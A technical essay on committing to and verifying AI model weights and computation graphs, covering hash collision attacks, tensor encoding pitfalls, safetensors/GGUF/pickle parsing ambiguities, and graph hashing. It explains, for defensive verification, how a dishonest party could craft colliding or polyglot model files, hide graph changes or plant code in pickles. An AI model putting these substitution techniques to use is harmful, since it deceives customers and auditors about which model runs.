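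Signature schemes may currently be weaker than hash functions. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026), Mozilla understands that the advance affects at least one widely used public-key system, a class that includes common signature schemes. The companies' statement doesn't mention hash functions. US agencies said the discoveries pose no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). If a signature scheme failed, an attacker could sign a substitute model in the developer's name, but a verifier who had saved the original digest would still detect the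 substitute.

The announcement also shows a gap in the evidence for collision resistance. Rogaway's theorem is about what anybody knows, but outsiders can see only what people publish. The two companies kept their findings from the public for some time before the announcement, and somebody who found a way to produce SHA-256 collisions could do the same.

### Honest and dishonest committers

The hash function needs to be collision-resistant only if the committer may be dishonest. If an honest developer publishes C, second-preimage resistance is enough, because an attacker has to find a different encoding that hashes to C.

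For older hash functions, the difference between second-preimage resistance and collision resistance can be large. By NIST's formula, SHA-1, which has 160-bit digests, still offers 132 bits of second-preimage resistance for a 16-gibibyte file. But Leurent and Peyrin, in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, reduced the work of finding a SHA-1 collision to about 2^61 hash computations, which anyone with a modest research budget can afford.

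The gap is even clearer for MD5, an older hash function. Researchers have been able to build useful MD5 collisions since 2009, but attacks that find an input for a given digest are still theoretical. *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) improved these attacks without making them practical. If an honest developer published a model's MD5 digest years ago, that digest probably still rules out a substitute made by somebody else.

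Relying on the developer's honesty is risky, because a verifier usually can't check it, and a customer who fully trusted the developer would have little need for a commitment. An honest developer can also commit to something that an attacker prepared. Leurent and Peyrin demonstrated this kind of attack on PGP, a system in which people sign each other's keys to confirm who owns them. They created two keys with the same SHA-1 digest, one with the attacker's name and one with the victim's. An honest person's signature on the first key is also valid for the second, so the attacker can use it to impersonate the victim.

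Model developers face the same problem when they include other people's files. Suppose a developer signs a list of SHA-1 digests, one for each file in a model's folder, and a contributor supplied the tokenizer. The contributor could prepare two tokenizers with the same digest, submit the harmless one, and later distribute the other under the developer's signature. Collision resistance would prevent this, but second-preimage resistance would not.

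### How MD5 and SHA-1 failed

An ordinary collision is hard to exploit because the attacker has little control over the colliding data. Both files start the same way, and then each has a few blocks of apparently random bytes that differ slightly. If a developer placed those bytes in the toy network's unused matrix, both files would encode the same function. To exploit the collision, the developer would need a model whose behavior depends on those bytes. The first published SHA-1 collision, in 2017, used a similar trick to make two PDFs with the same digest display different contents.

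A chosen-prefix collision is far more dangerous because the attacker can start with any two beginnings, P and P′, and calculate endings S and S′ such that H(P‖S) = H(P′‖S′). Researchers used this method to make two MD5-based web certificates with the same digest, and later to make a fake certificate authority that could vouch for any website.

SHA-1 took longer to break. Cryptanalysts described a theoretical collision attack in 2004, requiring an estimated 2^69 hash computations. NIST deprecated the function in 2011, and the first actual collision followed in 2017. Leurent and Peyrin then produced the first chosen-prefix collision in two months on 900 rented graphics cards. They paid $75,000 and estimated that a repeat would cost $45,000 and an ordinary collision $11,000.

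Leurent and Peyrin's method would also work on a model file. P would be the header and weights of the model that the laboratory tests, and P′ those of a cheaper model, padded to the same length. Each file would end with an unused tensor holding the bytes calculated to make the hashes match. Their attack used fewer than ten full blocks, so 640 bytes, or 160 four-byte numbers, would be enough. The toy network's z is too small for this, but nobody would notice 160 extra numbers in a model with billions of weights.

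SHA-1 was still in wide use when researchers produced a collision for it. Git, the version-control system that many developers use to publish models, relied on it to identify versions. A Git identifier based on SHA-1 is therefore no substitute for a SHA-256 digest if the developer may be dishonest.

SHA-256 is much stronger, although attacks on weakened versions have improved quickly. The full function mixes each block in 64 steps, and cryptanalysts measure progress by how many steps they can break. The record for collisions stood at 31 steps for more than a decade after 2013 (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search*). *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) then presented the first practical attack on 35 steps.

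*Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026, preprint) reduces the complexity of a collision attack on 36 steps of SHA-256 to 2^58.1, which is within practical reach. The complexity for 38 steps is 2^104.3, about 80 trillion times as much. The method doesn't produce an effective attack on 39 steps of SHA-256, though it does for the related SHA-512. The 26 steps still unbroken give the full function a wide margin, but the progress in 2026 is a reason to state the hash function beside every digest and have a replacement ready.

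If somebody breaks SHA-256's collision resistance, some commitments published before the break will still be binding. Suppose a developer published C in 2026 and learns how to find collisions in 2040. C is already fixed, so opening it to another model would take a second preimage. For MD5, finding a second preimage remained infeasible long after collisions became easy to find. But the verifier needs proof that C was public before the break, such as an entry in a dated public log. Otherwise the developer could create a colliding pair in 2040 and backdate the commitment.

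### What the encoding may leave out

The proof assumed that different models always get different bytes. If the commitment only has to fix the function, a weaker condition is enough:

if enc(M) = enc(M′), then F(M, E) = F(M′, E).

Models may share an encoding as long as they compute the same function under E. The proof needs only one change. If someone opens C to two models that compute different functions, the condition above implies that their encodings differ, so the two encodings are again a collision.

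An encoder may therefore drop comments, the author's name, notes about training and the toy network's z. Dropping z prevents anyone from giving the network a new digest by editing z, and it removes a convenient place to hide colliding bytes.

The weaker condition depends on the specification E, so an encoding can be safe under one specification and unsafe under another. Suppose an encoder rounds every weight to a 16-bit floating-point number. Changing the 2 in matrix a of the toy network to 2.0001 then leaves the encoded bytes the same. If E requires the software to round all weights to 16 bits before running the network, the two versions compute the same function. If E keeps the weights at 32 bits, their outputs for (1, 1) are (3, 2) and (3.0001, 2.0001), so a developer can open one commitment to two different functions.

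Safely omitting information from the encoding requires knowing every program that reads the model. For example, a loading program might use a seemingly harmless note in the file's metadata to choose a number format. Full injectivity is safer because it requires no such knowledge, and it also protects facts that don't affect the output. If the encoder drops the training record, a developer who claims that the model never saw a certain dataset can later rewrite the record without changing the commitment C.

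### Agreement between honest parties

Binding protects against cheating. Honest parties also want two people who have the same model to compute the same digest. For hashing, Wallez and colleagues recommend injectivity to prevent cheating and unique representation to ensure that honest parties' digests agree.

Parties who recompute the digest themselves need both a canonical encoding and a collision-resistant hash function. If an encoder writes named tensors in a random order each time, a commitment to the exact bytes is still binding, but honest parties who encode the model again may get different digests. With a canonical encoding and a simple checksum, they get the same digest, but the commitment isn't binding.

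### Different commitments can belong to the same function

The proof shows that two models with the same commitment compute the same function under E, unless somebody has found a collision. Two models with the same function can still have different commitments. With an injective encoding, for example, editing z changes the toy network's digest but none of its outputs. Networks can also be equivalent in ways that no simple encoder would detect.

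A failed check therefore doesn't prove that the model behaves differently. A hosting company that deletes z to save memory will fail the check even though its customers get the same outputs. The company can avoid the failure by keeping the original file and loading the network from it, or the developer can publish a second digest from an encoder that leaves out unused tensors.

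## Encoding the weights

Besides its values, each weight tensor has a name, a shape, a number type and a layout in memory, and changing any of these may change what the network computes. Model files usually record most of this information in a header, but software that hashes weights directly in memory has no header to rely on. For example, *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) computes digests of a whole model and of its separate layers on the graphics card that holds them. In such a scheme, the encoder has to add any of this information that is missing from the raw numbers.

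### Shape, number type and byte order

An encoder that leaves out the shapes of the weights can write the same bytes for two different networks. The numbers 1 to 6, for example, could fill a matrix with two rows and three columns, which turns three inputs into two outputs, or one with three rows and two columns, which turns two inputs into three outputs. If somebody swaps them, the software often stops with an error because the sizes no longer fit, but not always. Suppose a network adds the pair (10, 20) to a 2×2 matrix of zeros. If the pair has the shape [2], PyTorch adds it to each row, and both rows become (10, 20). If it has the shape [2, 1], PyTorch adds 10 to the whole first row and 20 to the whole second row, which gives (10, 10) and (20, 20).

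The number type matters just as much. The four bytes 00 00 80 3F (in hexadecimal) represent the single number 1.0 in float32, the usual 32-bit format, but the pair (0.0, 1.0) in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning. Recording the shape rules out this confusion, since one number and two numbers have different shapes, but it doesn't distinguish between formats of the same width. In float16, the other common 16-bit format, the same bytes represent the pair (0.0, 1.875).

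These readings assume little-endian order, in which the lowest-value byte comes first. Nearly all current computers use it. A big-endian program, which treats the first byte as the highest-value one, would read the same four bytes as a float32 number of about 4.6 × 10^−41, which is practically zero. If the encoder doesn't fix the byte order, two programs that assume different orders will get different functions from the same bytes. If two files store the same numbers in different orders and programs read both correctly, the function is the same but the digests differ. The simplest rule is to convert everything to little-endian before hashing.

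### Memory layout

A matrix can also have more than one layout in memory. PyTorch keeps a stride for each dimension, which is the number of places to move in memory to reach the next row or column. It normally stores matrix b of the toy network as 1, 1, 0, 1 with strides (2, 1), so each row begins two places after the previous one.

PyTorch transposes a matrix (swaps its rows and columns) by swapping the strides and leaving the numbers where they are in memory. The transpose of b therefore has the same stored numbers, type and 2×2 shape as b. An encoder that hashes raw memory without the strides gives both matrices the same digest, even though for x = (1, 1) the network outputs (3, 2) with b and (1, 3) with the transpose.

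Adding the strides to the hash input prevents this, but it can also give the same matrix different digests. The numbers 1, 0, 1, 1 with strides (1, 2) are matrix b stored column by column, and they get a different digest from the usual copy. An encoder can avoid both problems by copying every tensor into row-by-row order and leaving the strides out. The *safetensors* format works this way. *Crate safetensors*, Hugging Face's documentation of the format's reference library, requires programs to pack all tensors before saving them and allows no strides in the file.

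A different layout can still affect the last digits of a result, because the software may choose another kernel for it. The execution specification therefore has to fix the choice of kernel.

### Negative zero and NaN

Some differences in the bits have little or no effect on the output. Floating-point formats have two zeros. In float32, 0 is 00 00 00 00 and −0 is 00 00 00 80. The toy network's matrices contain five zeros, so their signs can be chosen in 32 ways, each with a different digest. At most, these choices change the sign of a zero in the toy network's output. As with canonical JSON, though, the sign matters if a network divides by a weight.

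NaN has 16,777,214 bit patterns in float32, distinguished by bits called the payload. Ordinary arithmetic on any of them produces another NaN, so the payload normally affects only the digest. It could change the network's function if an operator reinterpreted a weight's bits as an integer. Files may well contain NaNs, because the safetensors library doesn't check tensors for NaN or infinity. *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) pointed this out, and Hugging Face documented the behaviour but didn't change it.

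An encoder could merge the two zeros and all the NaNs, but it would have to make sure that no operator in the graph distinguishes them. Hashing the bits unchanged is safer. For the same reason, a verifier should compare two copies of a tensor byte by byte. Ordinary numerical comparison treats 0 and −0 as equal and a NaN as different from itself.

### Tied tensors, quantised weights and split files

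Language models often use the same matrix, called a tied tensor, both to turn words into numbers and to turn numbers back into words. A file may store this matrix once or twice. In safetensors, two names can't point to the same bytes, so the program that saves the model has to write a second copy or drop one of the names. If the loading program handles both versions correctly, the two files produce the same model but have different digests.

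Tying matrices can change the function a network computes. Suppose the toy network's file stores both a and b, and a setting in a separate configuration file makes the software use a in place of b. For the input (1, 1), the output is (3, 2) with the setting off and (1, 4) with it on. The weights file is identical in both cases, so a commitment to that file alone is consistent with both outputs. Tying also changes the effect of later edits to the model. If the 2 in a becomes a 3 and the matrices are tied, the output becomes (1, 9). If the file instead holds two separate copies of a and the edit changes only the first, the output is (1, 6).

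A quantised model stores small integers together with a scale, and the software multiplies the two to recover approximate weights. Matrix a could be stored as the integers 1, 0, 0, 2 with a scale of 1. If the encoder hashes the integers but not the scale, someone can change the scale to 2, which doubles the output for (1, 1) to (6, 4) without changing the digest. The same matrix could also be stored as 2, 0, 0, 4 with a scale of 0.5, which gives a different digest.

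The encoding should also include the rule for unpacking the integers. Two 4-bit numbers fit in one byte, so the byte 0x21 could be the pair (1, 2) or (2, 1). The name of a quantisation scheme may not be enough to identify the rule. GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers, has a separate field for the quantisation version because the version may change while the scheme keeps its name, according to the format's specification, ggml's *gguf.md*. The field is required whenever any tensor is quantised.

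Large models are usually split into several files, called shards. If each file could hold at most 32 bytes of tensor data, the toy network would need two files, one for a and b and another for z. With a 16-byte limit, it would need three. The split affects the file digests but not the function the network computes, as long as the loader ends up with the same named tensors.

Hashing each shard of a checkpoint may not determine a single model if two shards contain the same tensor name. Suppose the first shard holds a and b, and the second holds z and a different b with the rows (3, 0) and (0, 3). Each file is valid on its own. For x = (1, 1), a loader that keeps the first b gets (3, 2), and one that lets later shards overwrite earlier ones gets (3, 6). The commitment should therefore cover the complete list of shards and any index that assigns names to them, and verifiers should reject a name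 that occurs twice. GGUF's naming convention puts the shard's number and the total number of shards in the file name, for example 00003-of-00009, and a hash of the file's contents doesn't cover the file name.

### A commitment without tensor names

Yao and colleagues give an explicit rule for hashing weights. They start from PyTorch's dictionary of named tensors, sort the names alphabetically, and compute one digest per tensor:

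leaf(k) = H(canon(T[k]))

Here T[k] is the tensor named k, H is SHA-256, and canon writes out the tensor's raw bytes, number type, shape and stride. The digests are the leaves of a Merkle tree, which combines them step by step into a single published value, the root. Sorting the leaves alphabetically by tensor name puts "layer.10" before "layer.2", so a verifier whose software sorts numerically would get a different root for the same model.

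The rule deals with shape, type and stride, but canon as printed doesn't include the name k. The name affects only where the leaf goes in the order. Two dictionaries with different names therefore get the same root if the same matrices come out in the same order:

| Position | Matrix | Names in dictionary 1 | Names in dictionary 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rows (1, 0) and (0, 2) | a | 0 |
| 2 | rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) | b | a |
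| 3 | rows (3, 0) and (0, 3) | z | b |

Both cases use the computation graph y = b·ReLU(a·x), which looks up its matrices by name. With dictionary 1, it is the original toy network and outputs (3, 2) for x = (1, 1). With dictionary 2, a·x is (2, 1) for the same input, and multiplying by the new b gives (6, 3). Both dictionaries have the same three leaves and the same root. The hash function received identical inputs, so this is not a hash collision.

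Yao and colleagues also commit to the graph, using a signature for each operator that includes the names it refers to. This doesn't distinguish the two versions, because both have the same graph, which refers to a and b but doesn't specify which leaf is a. In a dispute, the company that ran the model has to prove that the tensors it used lie under the published root. It could prove this for either version, because all three matrices lie under that root.

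The trick requires a tensor that the graph never reads. If the graph refers to every stored tensor, it contains every name, and sorting the names shows which leaf belongs to each. In the toy network, the unused matrix makes it possible to shift the names by one place.

The example also assumes that the developer hasn't committed to the list of names anywhere else. The formula is a summary, and the software behind it may well include the name in each leaf or check the names separately, but the printed version is incomplete as a rule to copy.

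The repair is to hash the name together with the tensor:

leaf(k) = H(L(k) ‖ k ‖ canon(T[k]))

where L(k) is the length of the name in a fixed number of bytes. The first leaf then contains "a" in one version and "0" in the other, so the roots differ. Names are essential because loaders rely on them. For example, onnx-safetensors' *Source code for onnx_safetensors._safetensors_io* shows a loader that collects the tensors of a safetensors file in a dictionary keyed by name before it applies them to an ONNX model.

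### Three storage formats

A developer who hashes the model file instead of designing an encoder depends on the file format's rules. In each of the three common formats below, the same tensors can be stored as many different files. The formats differ more in how easily two programs can read different tensors from the same file.

| | safetensors | GGUF | pickle |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a writer may vary | Order of tensors and notes, spaces | Order, alignment, integer width | Any program that builds the same object |
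| Duplicate names | Forbidden, but some readers accept them | No rule | A later value replaces an earlier one |
| Data that belongs to no tensor | Forbidden | No rule against it | Ignored after the end marker |
| Running code while loading | No | No | Yes, unless the loader restricts it |

### Safetensors

A safetensors file begins with eight bytes that give the length of its header, which is JSON text. The numbers after the header are always little-endian. The header may also contain free-form notes under the name `__metadata__`.

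The reference library's output is almost deterministic. In safetensors' *tensor.rs*, the writer sorts tensors by number type and then by name, and pads the header with spaces to a multiple of eight bytes, but the order of the notes can vary. In the bug report *Metadata written in random order*, karl3wm saved the same 16 notes twice with version 0.5.3 and found them in a different order each time. Two people who save identical tensors and notes with the same library can therefore get different digests if the file has more than one note.

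Readers have to accept many encodings that this writer doesn't produce, because earlier versions of the library ordered the tensors differently. The toy network's three header entries can come in six orders and its three blocks of data in another six, so the same model can be stored as 36 different files, even without changes in spacing. This doesn't let a dishonest developer open one commitment to two models, but a verifier has to hash the original file rather than a newly saved copy, whose bytes may differ.

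The more serious question is whether one file can yield two models. Dahlgren and colleagues at the security firm Trail of Bits looked into this in March 2023 for the research group EleutherAI. They reported ten problems, none of high severity. At the time, the library checked that the tensors followed one another without gaps, but not that the file ended after the last one. Anyone could therefore append a second model in another format. One program would read the file as safetensors and load the first model, while another would read it as a Keras file and load the second. Files that are valid in two formats are called polyglots. The auditors made working examples with four other formats and included them in their report, which is both a PDF and a ZIP archive.

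Hugging Face resolved nine of the ten problems. The tenth concerned tensors with no elements, which the library still accepts because PyTorch produces them. The current reader rejects a file with a gap between tensors or any data after the last one. These checks do not prevent every polyglot, although Hugging Face claims in its documentation that they do. ZIP programs look for an archive's index at the end of a file and tolerate other data before it, so a developer could store a ZIP archive in an unused tensor at the end of the file. Every byte would belong to a tensor, and the file would still open as an archive. Publishing the format's name with the digest prevents this, provided that verifiers refuse to load the file as anything else.

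Hugging Face forbids duplicate names in the header but warns that some parsers may not follow the rule, and checking for gaps doesn't always reveal duplicates. Suppose the header of the toy network's file lists a, b and z correctly and then lists b and z again with their positions swapped. For x = (1, 1), a reader that keeps the first entry for each name gets the original network and outputs (3, 2), while one that keeps the last entry uses the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 3) as b and outputs (3, 6). In both cases, the tensors cover the data exactly, without gaps.

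Dahlgren and colleagues found such a difference among real programs. An independent reader written in Python accepted duplicate names, whereas they reported that the reference library rejects them because serde, the Rust software it uses to read JSON, does so. The library's current code may not reject duplicates. It puts the tensor entries into a hash map, which holds one entry per name, and does not itself check for duplicates at that point. Serde normally fills such a map by letting later entries replace earlier ones. A verifier should therefore check the raw header for duplicates before using the library.

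The library also departs from its specification in a smaller way. The header must begin with an opening brace, but the programmers have disabled the check for this, so the library accepts a header that starts with a space, which a stricter parser would reject. Dahlgren and colleagues recommended replacing JSON with a simple binary header and adding a signature and a version number at the start of the file. The format includes neither change.

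### GGUF

GGUF has both features that the auditors found missing from safetensors. Each file starts with the letters GGUF and a version number. Each text field begins with its length, stored in eight bytes, so a program can tell where the field ends. The format is also meant to hold everything needed to load the model, including settings that safetensors leaves to other files.

However, the format gives writers a lot of freedom. Each tensor must start at a multiple of the file's alignment, which is 32 bytes unless the file sets another multiple of 8. The toy matrices take 16 bytes each, so by default they start at bytes 0, 32 and 64 of the data section, with zeros in between. With an alignment of 16, they start at bytes 0, 16 and 32. Writers may also choose the order of the settings, and some store counts as 32-bit integers while others use 64 bits.

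Several points in ggml's specification leave room for readers to disagree:

- Files can be big-endian, but the specification provides no marker for this and tells readers to assume little-endian. In practice the version number gives a clue, since a big-endian 3 looks like 50,331,648 to a little-endian reader.
- If a file omits a setting, a reader may either use a default or stop with an error, so two readers could use different defaults.
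- The rules for names limit their length and, for settings, their characters. They don't require names to be unique.
- The entry for a tensor's dimensions doesn't give their order. The Python code in *gguf writer* writes them in reverse, so a 2×3 matrix gets the dimensions 3 and 2. A reader that didn't reverse them would treat it as a 3×2 matrix.

The same Python code logs a warning when a program adds a setting twice. When hanzo-ml, a machine-learning library in Rust, reads a file, it stores the settings and tensor descriptions in tables with one entry per name. It can therefore keep only one of two duplicates, and another program may keep the other.

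The specification also doesn't require the tensors to fill the data section, so a developer could append a ZIP archive to a GGUF file, much as the auditors did with safetensors. The letters at the start of the file prevent a polyglot only if its second format needs its own signature in the same place. Individual readers may be stricter than the specification on any of these points, which is a reason to name the exact reader as well as the format.

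### Pickle

Pickle is Python's general format for saving objects, and PyTorch uses it by default. A pickle file is a small program that rebuilds the object, and many different programs can rebuild the same object. For instance, adding one instruction that creates a value and another that discards it changes the file's digest but not the object. Even an honest user who loads a tensor and saves it again may get different bytes.

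Pickle has a worse problem, because its instructions can call almost any Python function. A malicious file could look up the computer's name or the date and then decide which numbers to put in matrix b. The laboratory and the customer would hash the same bytes, load them with the same correctly working software, and get different networks. With the other two formats, this can happen only if the two parties use programs that interpret the file differently. Pickle files also refer to functions in the installed software by name instead of containing their code, so an update to PyTorch could in principle change the network that gets loaded.

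PyTorch offers a restricted mode that loads only tensors and a few other approved types, and recent versions use it by default. A developer can avoid the problem by converting the model to safetensors and committing to the new file. But the conversion has to load the pickle first. Dahlgren and colleagues found that Hugging Face's conversion script loaded it in the unrestricted mode, so a malicious model could run code on the computer converting it. Hugging Face responded by adding a warning and a confirmation prompt. Anyone who converts a stranger's file should do it on an isolated machine, and the laboratory should test the converted file, since the original may have produced different weights on another machine.

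## Encoding the computation graph and its attributes

A commitment to every weight does not determine how the software uses them. For example, removing the toy network's ReLU changes its output for x = (−1, 1) from (2, 2) to (1, 2) without changing any weight matrix.

Changing an attribute can matter as much as deleting an operator:

- Layer normalisation, which rescales a list of numbers to a standard spread, divides by the square root of the variance plus epsilon. It turns (0.001, −0.001) into about (0.3, −0.3) if epsilon is 0.00001, and into about (1, −1) if epsilon is 10^−12.
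- Softmax turns numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, and its axis attribute sets the direction in which they add up. For a matrix of zeros with two rows and three columns, every output is 1/3 if the shares add up along each row and 1/2 if they add up along each column.
- A causal mask in a language model keeps later words from influencing how the model represents earlier ones. Without the mask, the same weights produce different representations.
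- Rotary position encoding marks a word's position by rotating pairs of numbers, and a constant called the base sets how fast they turn. In an attention head with 128 numbers, the slowest pair has turned by about 66 degrees at position 10,000 if the base is 10,000, but by only 1.4 degrees if the base is 500,000.

Researchers have shown that this gap is dangerous by hiding unwanted behaviour in a model's graph while leaving its weights untouched.

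### One signature for each operator

Yao and colleagues commit to the graph by computing a signature for each operator n:

σ(n) = canon(name(n), op(n), target(n), args(n), kwargs(n))

This signature describes the operator and, unlike a digital signature, involves no key. The name labels the operator's result, op is the kind of node, and the target is the function, layer or stored tensor that the node refers to. The last two fields are the node's positional and keyword arguments. Yao and colleagues combine the digests of these signatures into a graph root, in the same way as for the weights.

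A node has the same five fields in torch.fx, a toolkit that records a PyTorch network as a graph (PyTorch's *torch.fx* (2020) documents them). If the toy network's code calls PyTorch's functions for matrix multiplication and ReLU, the recording, called a trace, contains seven nodes:

| Name | Kind | Target | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | input | x | none |
| a | stored tensor | a | none |
| matmul | function call | torch.matmul | a, x |
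| relu | function call | torch.relu | matmul |
| b | stored tensor | b | none |
| matmul_1 | function call | torch.matmul | b, relu |
| output | output | output | matmul_1 |

The arguments in each signature specify the graph's connections, so no separate list is needed. For example, matmul_1 has relu among its arguments, so data flows from the ReLU to the last multiplication. Deleting the ReLU removes one row and changes the arguments of matmul_1 to b and matmul. Both changes alter the graph root.

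### Settings that the trace leaves out

PyTorch's standard layers are objects called modules. By default, torch.fx records a call to one of these modules as a single node and doesn't trace the operations inside it. The node's target is the module's name, and its arguments are only the module's input data.

Suppose a convolution adds two neighbouring numbers at a time. It turns 1, 2, 3, 4 into 3, 5, 7 with a stride of 1, and into 3, 7 with a stride of 2. If the programmer wrote it as a module called "conv", the trace contains the same node in both cases, a call to "conv" with the argument x. The stride is stored in the module object, which neither the signature nor the dictionary of weights covers.

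The same gap can hide the removal of the toy network's ReLU. If the ReLU is a module called "act", a developer can replace it with PyTorch's Identity module, which returns its input unchanged. Neither module has any weights, and the trace contains a call to "act" either way. Every signature and weight digest stays the same, but the output for (−1, 1) changes from (2, 2) to (1, 2).

Yao and colleagues avoid this problem if they trace at the level they describe. They define an operator as a primitive function on tensors, such as a matrix multiplication or a convolution, and at that level the stride is an argument to the convolution. PyTorch's newer tool torch.export also records primitive functions. But the signature formula is the same at both levels, so a developer who adopts it also has to specify the level of the trace.

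PyTorch's documentation uses dropout to show that the way code calls an operator can determine whether the traced graph fixes its training flag. Dropout sets randomly chosen values to zero during training and should do nothing afterwards. If the code calls dropout as a function, a trace made during training contains the argument "training = True", and the traced network keeps dropping values even after the programmer switches it to evaluation mode. In PyTorch's example, all 15 outputs differed from the inputs they should have matched. If the code uses the dropout module instead, the switch works because the flag stays in the module, so a commitment to the graph doesn't fix the flag.

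Even a trace of primitive functions refers to stored tensors by name. Many language models calculate the causal mask or the frequencies of the position encoding once and store them in a buffer. PyTorch lets programmers mark a buffer as non-persistent, which excludes it from the dictionary of saved tensors. A scheme that hashes only this dictionary and the graph covers the buffer's name but not its values. Someone could then change the position encoding's base from 10,000 to 500,000 without changing either root. The encoder therefore has to include these buffers, or the graph has to include the calculation that fills them.

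Custom code causes a similar problem. The torch.fx tracer can't follow an "if" statement whose condition depends on the input, so programmers may wrap such code in a function that the tracer records as one call. The graph then contains the function's name but not its code, so anyone can edit the code without changing the graph. If the condition depends only on a setting, the tracer can record whichever branch the setting selects. In PyTorch's example, a network has a switch that turns its ReLU on or off. The switch doesn't appear in the trace, and the ReLU appears only if the switch was on.

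Tracing can also change what a network computes. If the code draws fresh random numbers on every run, the tracer may draw them once and store them as constants. The laboratory should therefore test the traced graph instead of the original program, and the server should run that graph too.

### Many descriptions of one graph

A complete graph can still have many encodings. The list of nodes must be in topological order, with each node after the nodes whose results it uses. PyTorch has a function that checks this, but several orders usually pass. In the toy network's trace, the node for b can go in any of four places between the input and the last multiplication. In a language model, each attention layer typically multiplies the same data by three different matrices, and these multiplications can come in any of six orders. A model with 32 such layers has at least 6^32 valid orders, about 8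 × 10^24.

Software can produce different node orders by accident. According to PyTorch, a program that inserts nodes while looping over an unordered set may order them differently each time it runs.

Yao and colleagues' protocol requires everyone to list the model's operations in the same order, because it settles disputes by position in the list. The company that ran the model cuts the list into slices and identifies each by its start and end. The challenger then picks the earliest slice with a wrong result. Two honest people who ordered the operations differently would cut the model into different slices.

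Node names also vary between tools. One may call the second multiplication matmul_1 and another mul2. Yao and colleagues include the name in the signature, so renaming a node changes its digest and the digest of every node that uses its result. Renaming relu in the toy network changes two of the seven digests, and with them the root, without changing any output.

Programmers can also write the same setting in several ways. They can state a default value or omit it, pass an argument by position or by keyword, and refer to the last axis of a three-dimensional tensor as 2 or −1. To remove this variation, the encoder fills in every default, converts positional arguments to keyword arguments, counts axes from the front and sorts the attributes by name.

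The torch.fx function normalized_arguments matches arguments to their keywords and fills in defaults. PyTorch labels it experimental, and it returns None if it can't match the arguments. It can't recover the stride of a convolution module, because the stride isn't an argument of the call.

### Hashing each node from its inputs

An encoder can remove both names and order by giving each node a digest that depends on the digests of its inputs:

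d(n) = H(operator, version, attributes, d(first input), d(second input), …)

The parts need lengths or another injective way of joining them, and a tag that separates operators from stored tensors and from the network's inputs. Leaving out the version for now, the toy network has six digests:

- d₁ = H(input 1)
- d₂ = H(tensor a)
- d₃ = H(MatMul, d₂, d₁)
- d₄ = H(ReLU, d₃)
- d₅ = H(tensor b)
- d₆ = H(MatMul, d₅, d₄)

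Here "tensor a" stands for the type, shape and numbers of a, without its name. The last digest, d₆, commits to the whole network. It is the same for every valid order of the nodes and every choice of names, and the unused matrix z does not affect it. Deleting the ReLU changes the last digest to H(MatMul, d₅, d₃), which could equal d₆ only through a collision.

The general proof works backwards from the output. If two networks have the same final digest and nobody has found a collision, then their last operators are the same, with the same attributes and input digests. The same argument applies to each input in turn, back to the stored tensors and the network's inputs. The two networks therefore apply the same operators, with the same attributes, to the same data.

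The encoder should compute each digest once and store it. Suppose a network adds its input to itself, then adds the result to itself, and so on for 40 steps. There are 2^40 paths (about a trillion) from the output back to the input, but the encoder needs only 41 digests.

The proof fails for networks with random operators. For example, one network might draw a random number r and output r − r, which is always zero, while another draws two random numbers, r and s, and outputs r − s. All the draws have the same operator and attributes and no inputs, so they have the same digest. The two networks therefore have the same digest too. To prevent this, the encoder has to give each draw its own identifier or treat the random numbers as inputs.

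Operators that overwrite existing data also break it. Suppose someone adds a node to the toy network that doubles the ReLU's output in place, just before the last multiplication. No other node refers to the new node's result, so the calculation of d₆ never reaches it, even though the output for (1, 1) changes from (3, 2) to (6, 4). PyTorch has a similar problem when it deletes unused nodes, and according to its documentation, its method for detecting such side effects has very poor coverage. An encoder can avoid the problem by accepting only graphs whose operators return new results and change nothing else.

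### Local names and alpha-equivalence

Compilers also need to recognise when two pieces of a program are the same. Maziarz, Ellis and colleagues (2021), in *Hashing Modulo Alpha-Equivalence*, distinguish four meanings of "the same":

| Equivalence | Differences it ignores | Example of two equivalent expressions |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | None | x + y and x + y |
| Alpha | Names of local variables | The function that maps x to x + y, and the one that maps p to p + y |
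| Graph | Also the order and naming of intermediate results | Computing e₁ before e₂ and adding them, and computing e₂ before e₁ and adding them as e₁ + e₂ |
| Semantic | Anything that doesn't affect the value | 3 + x + 4 and 7 + x |

Hashing each node from its inputs identifies networks with equivalent graphs. No algorithm can decide semantic equivalence in general, so two networks that compute the same function may have different digests. For example, PyTorch's documentation shows how to replace ReLU(x) with (x > 0)·x, which is mathematically the same function but has a different graph. In floating-point arithmetic, the two differ when x is minus infinity, because ReLU returns 0 but the product is zero times minus infinity, which is NaN.

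Names become a problem again when a graph contains a smaller graph, such as a loop body. The expressions x + 2 and y + 2 differ if x and y are values defined outside the smaller graph. But a function that takes x and returns x + 2 is the same as one that takes y and returns y + 2, so the function's digest can't be built from a digest of x + 2 that includes the name x.

One solution is to replace each local name with a number before hashing the body, and to leave outside names unchanged. In a model, the encoder can replace an outside name with the digest of the value it refers to. When functions are nested, this method hashes the same inner code repeatedly. Maziarz and colleagues tested it on a 12-layer version of the language model BERT, whose graph had 12,975 nodes, and it took 820 milliseconds, while their faster method took 3.6. Blaauwbroek, Olšák and Geuvers (2024), in *Hashing Modulo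 Context-Sensitive α-Equivalence*, reduced the theoretical running time further, from about n(log n)² steps to n log n.

A developer computes a commitment only once, so 820 milliseconds is fast enough. Resistance to deliberate collisions is more important, and Maziarz and colleagues' method doesn't offer it. They gain speed by combining some digests with XOR, a bitwise operation that is its own inverse, and they call this cryptographically weak. They prove that with 128-bit digests, the chance of any accidental collision within a program of a billion nodes is below one in ten billion. But the proof assumes that the hash functions are chosen at random and that no attacker can design programs to make them collide.

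Such an attacker could use linear algebra to find collisions in the XOR. Among any 257 digests of 256 bits, some group must XOR to zero, and a computer can find it in a fraction of a second. Splitting that group in two gives two different sets of digests with the same XOR. The slower method with SHA-256 is therefore the better choice for a commitment.

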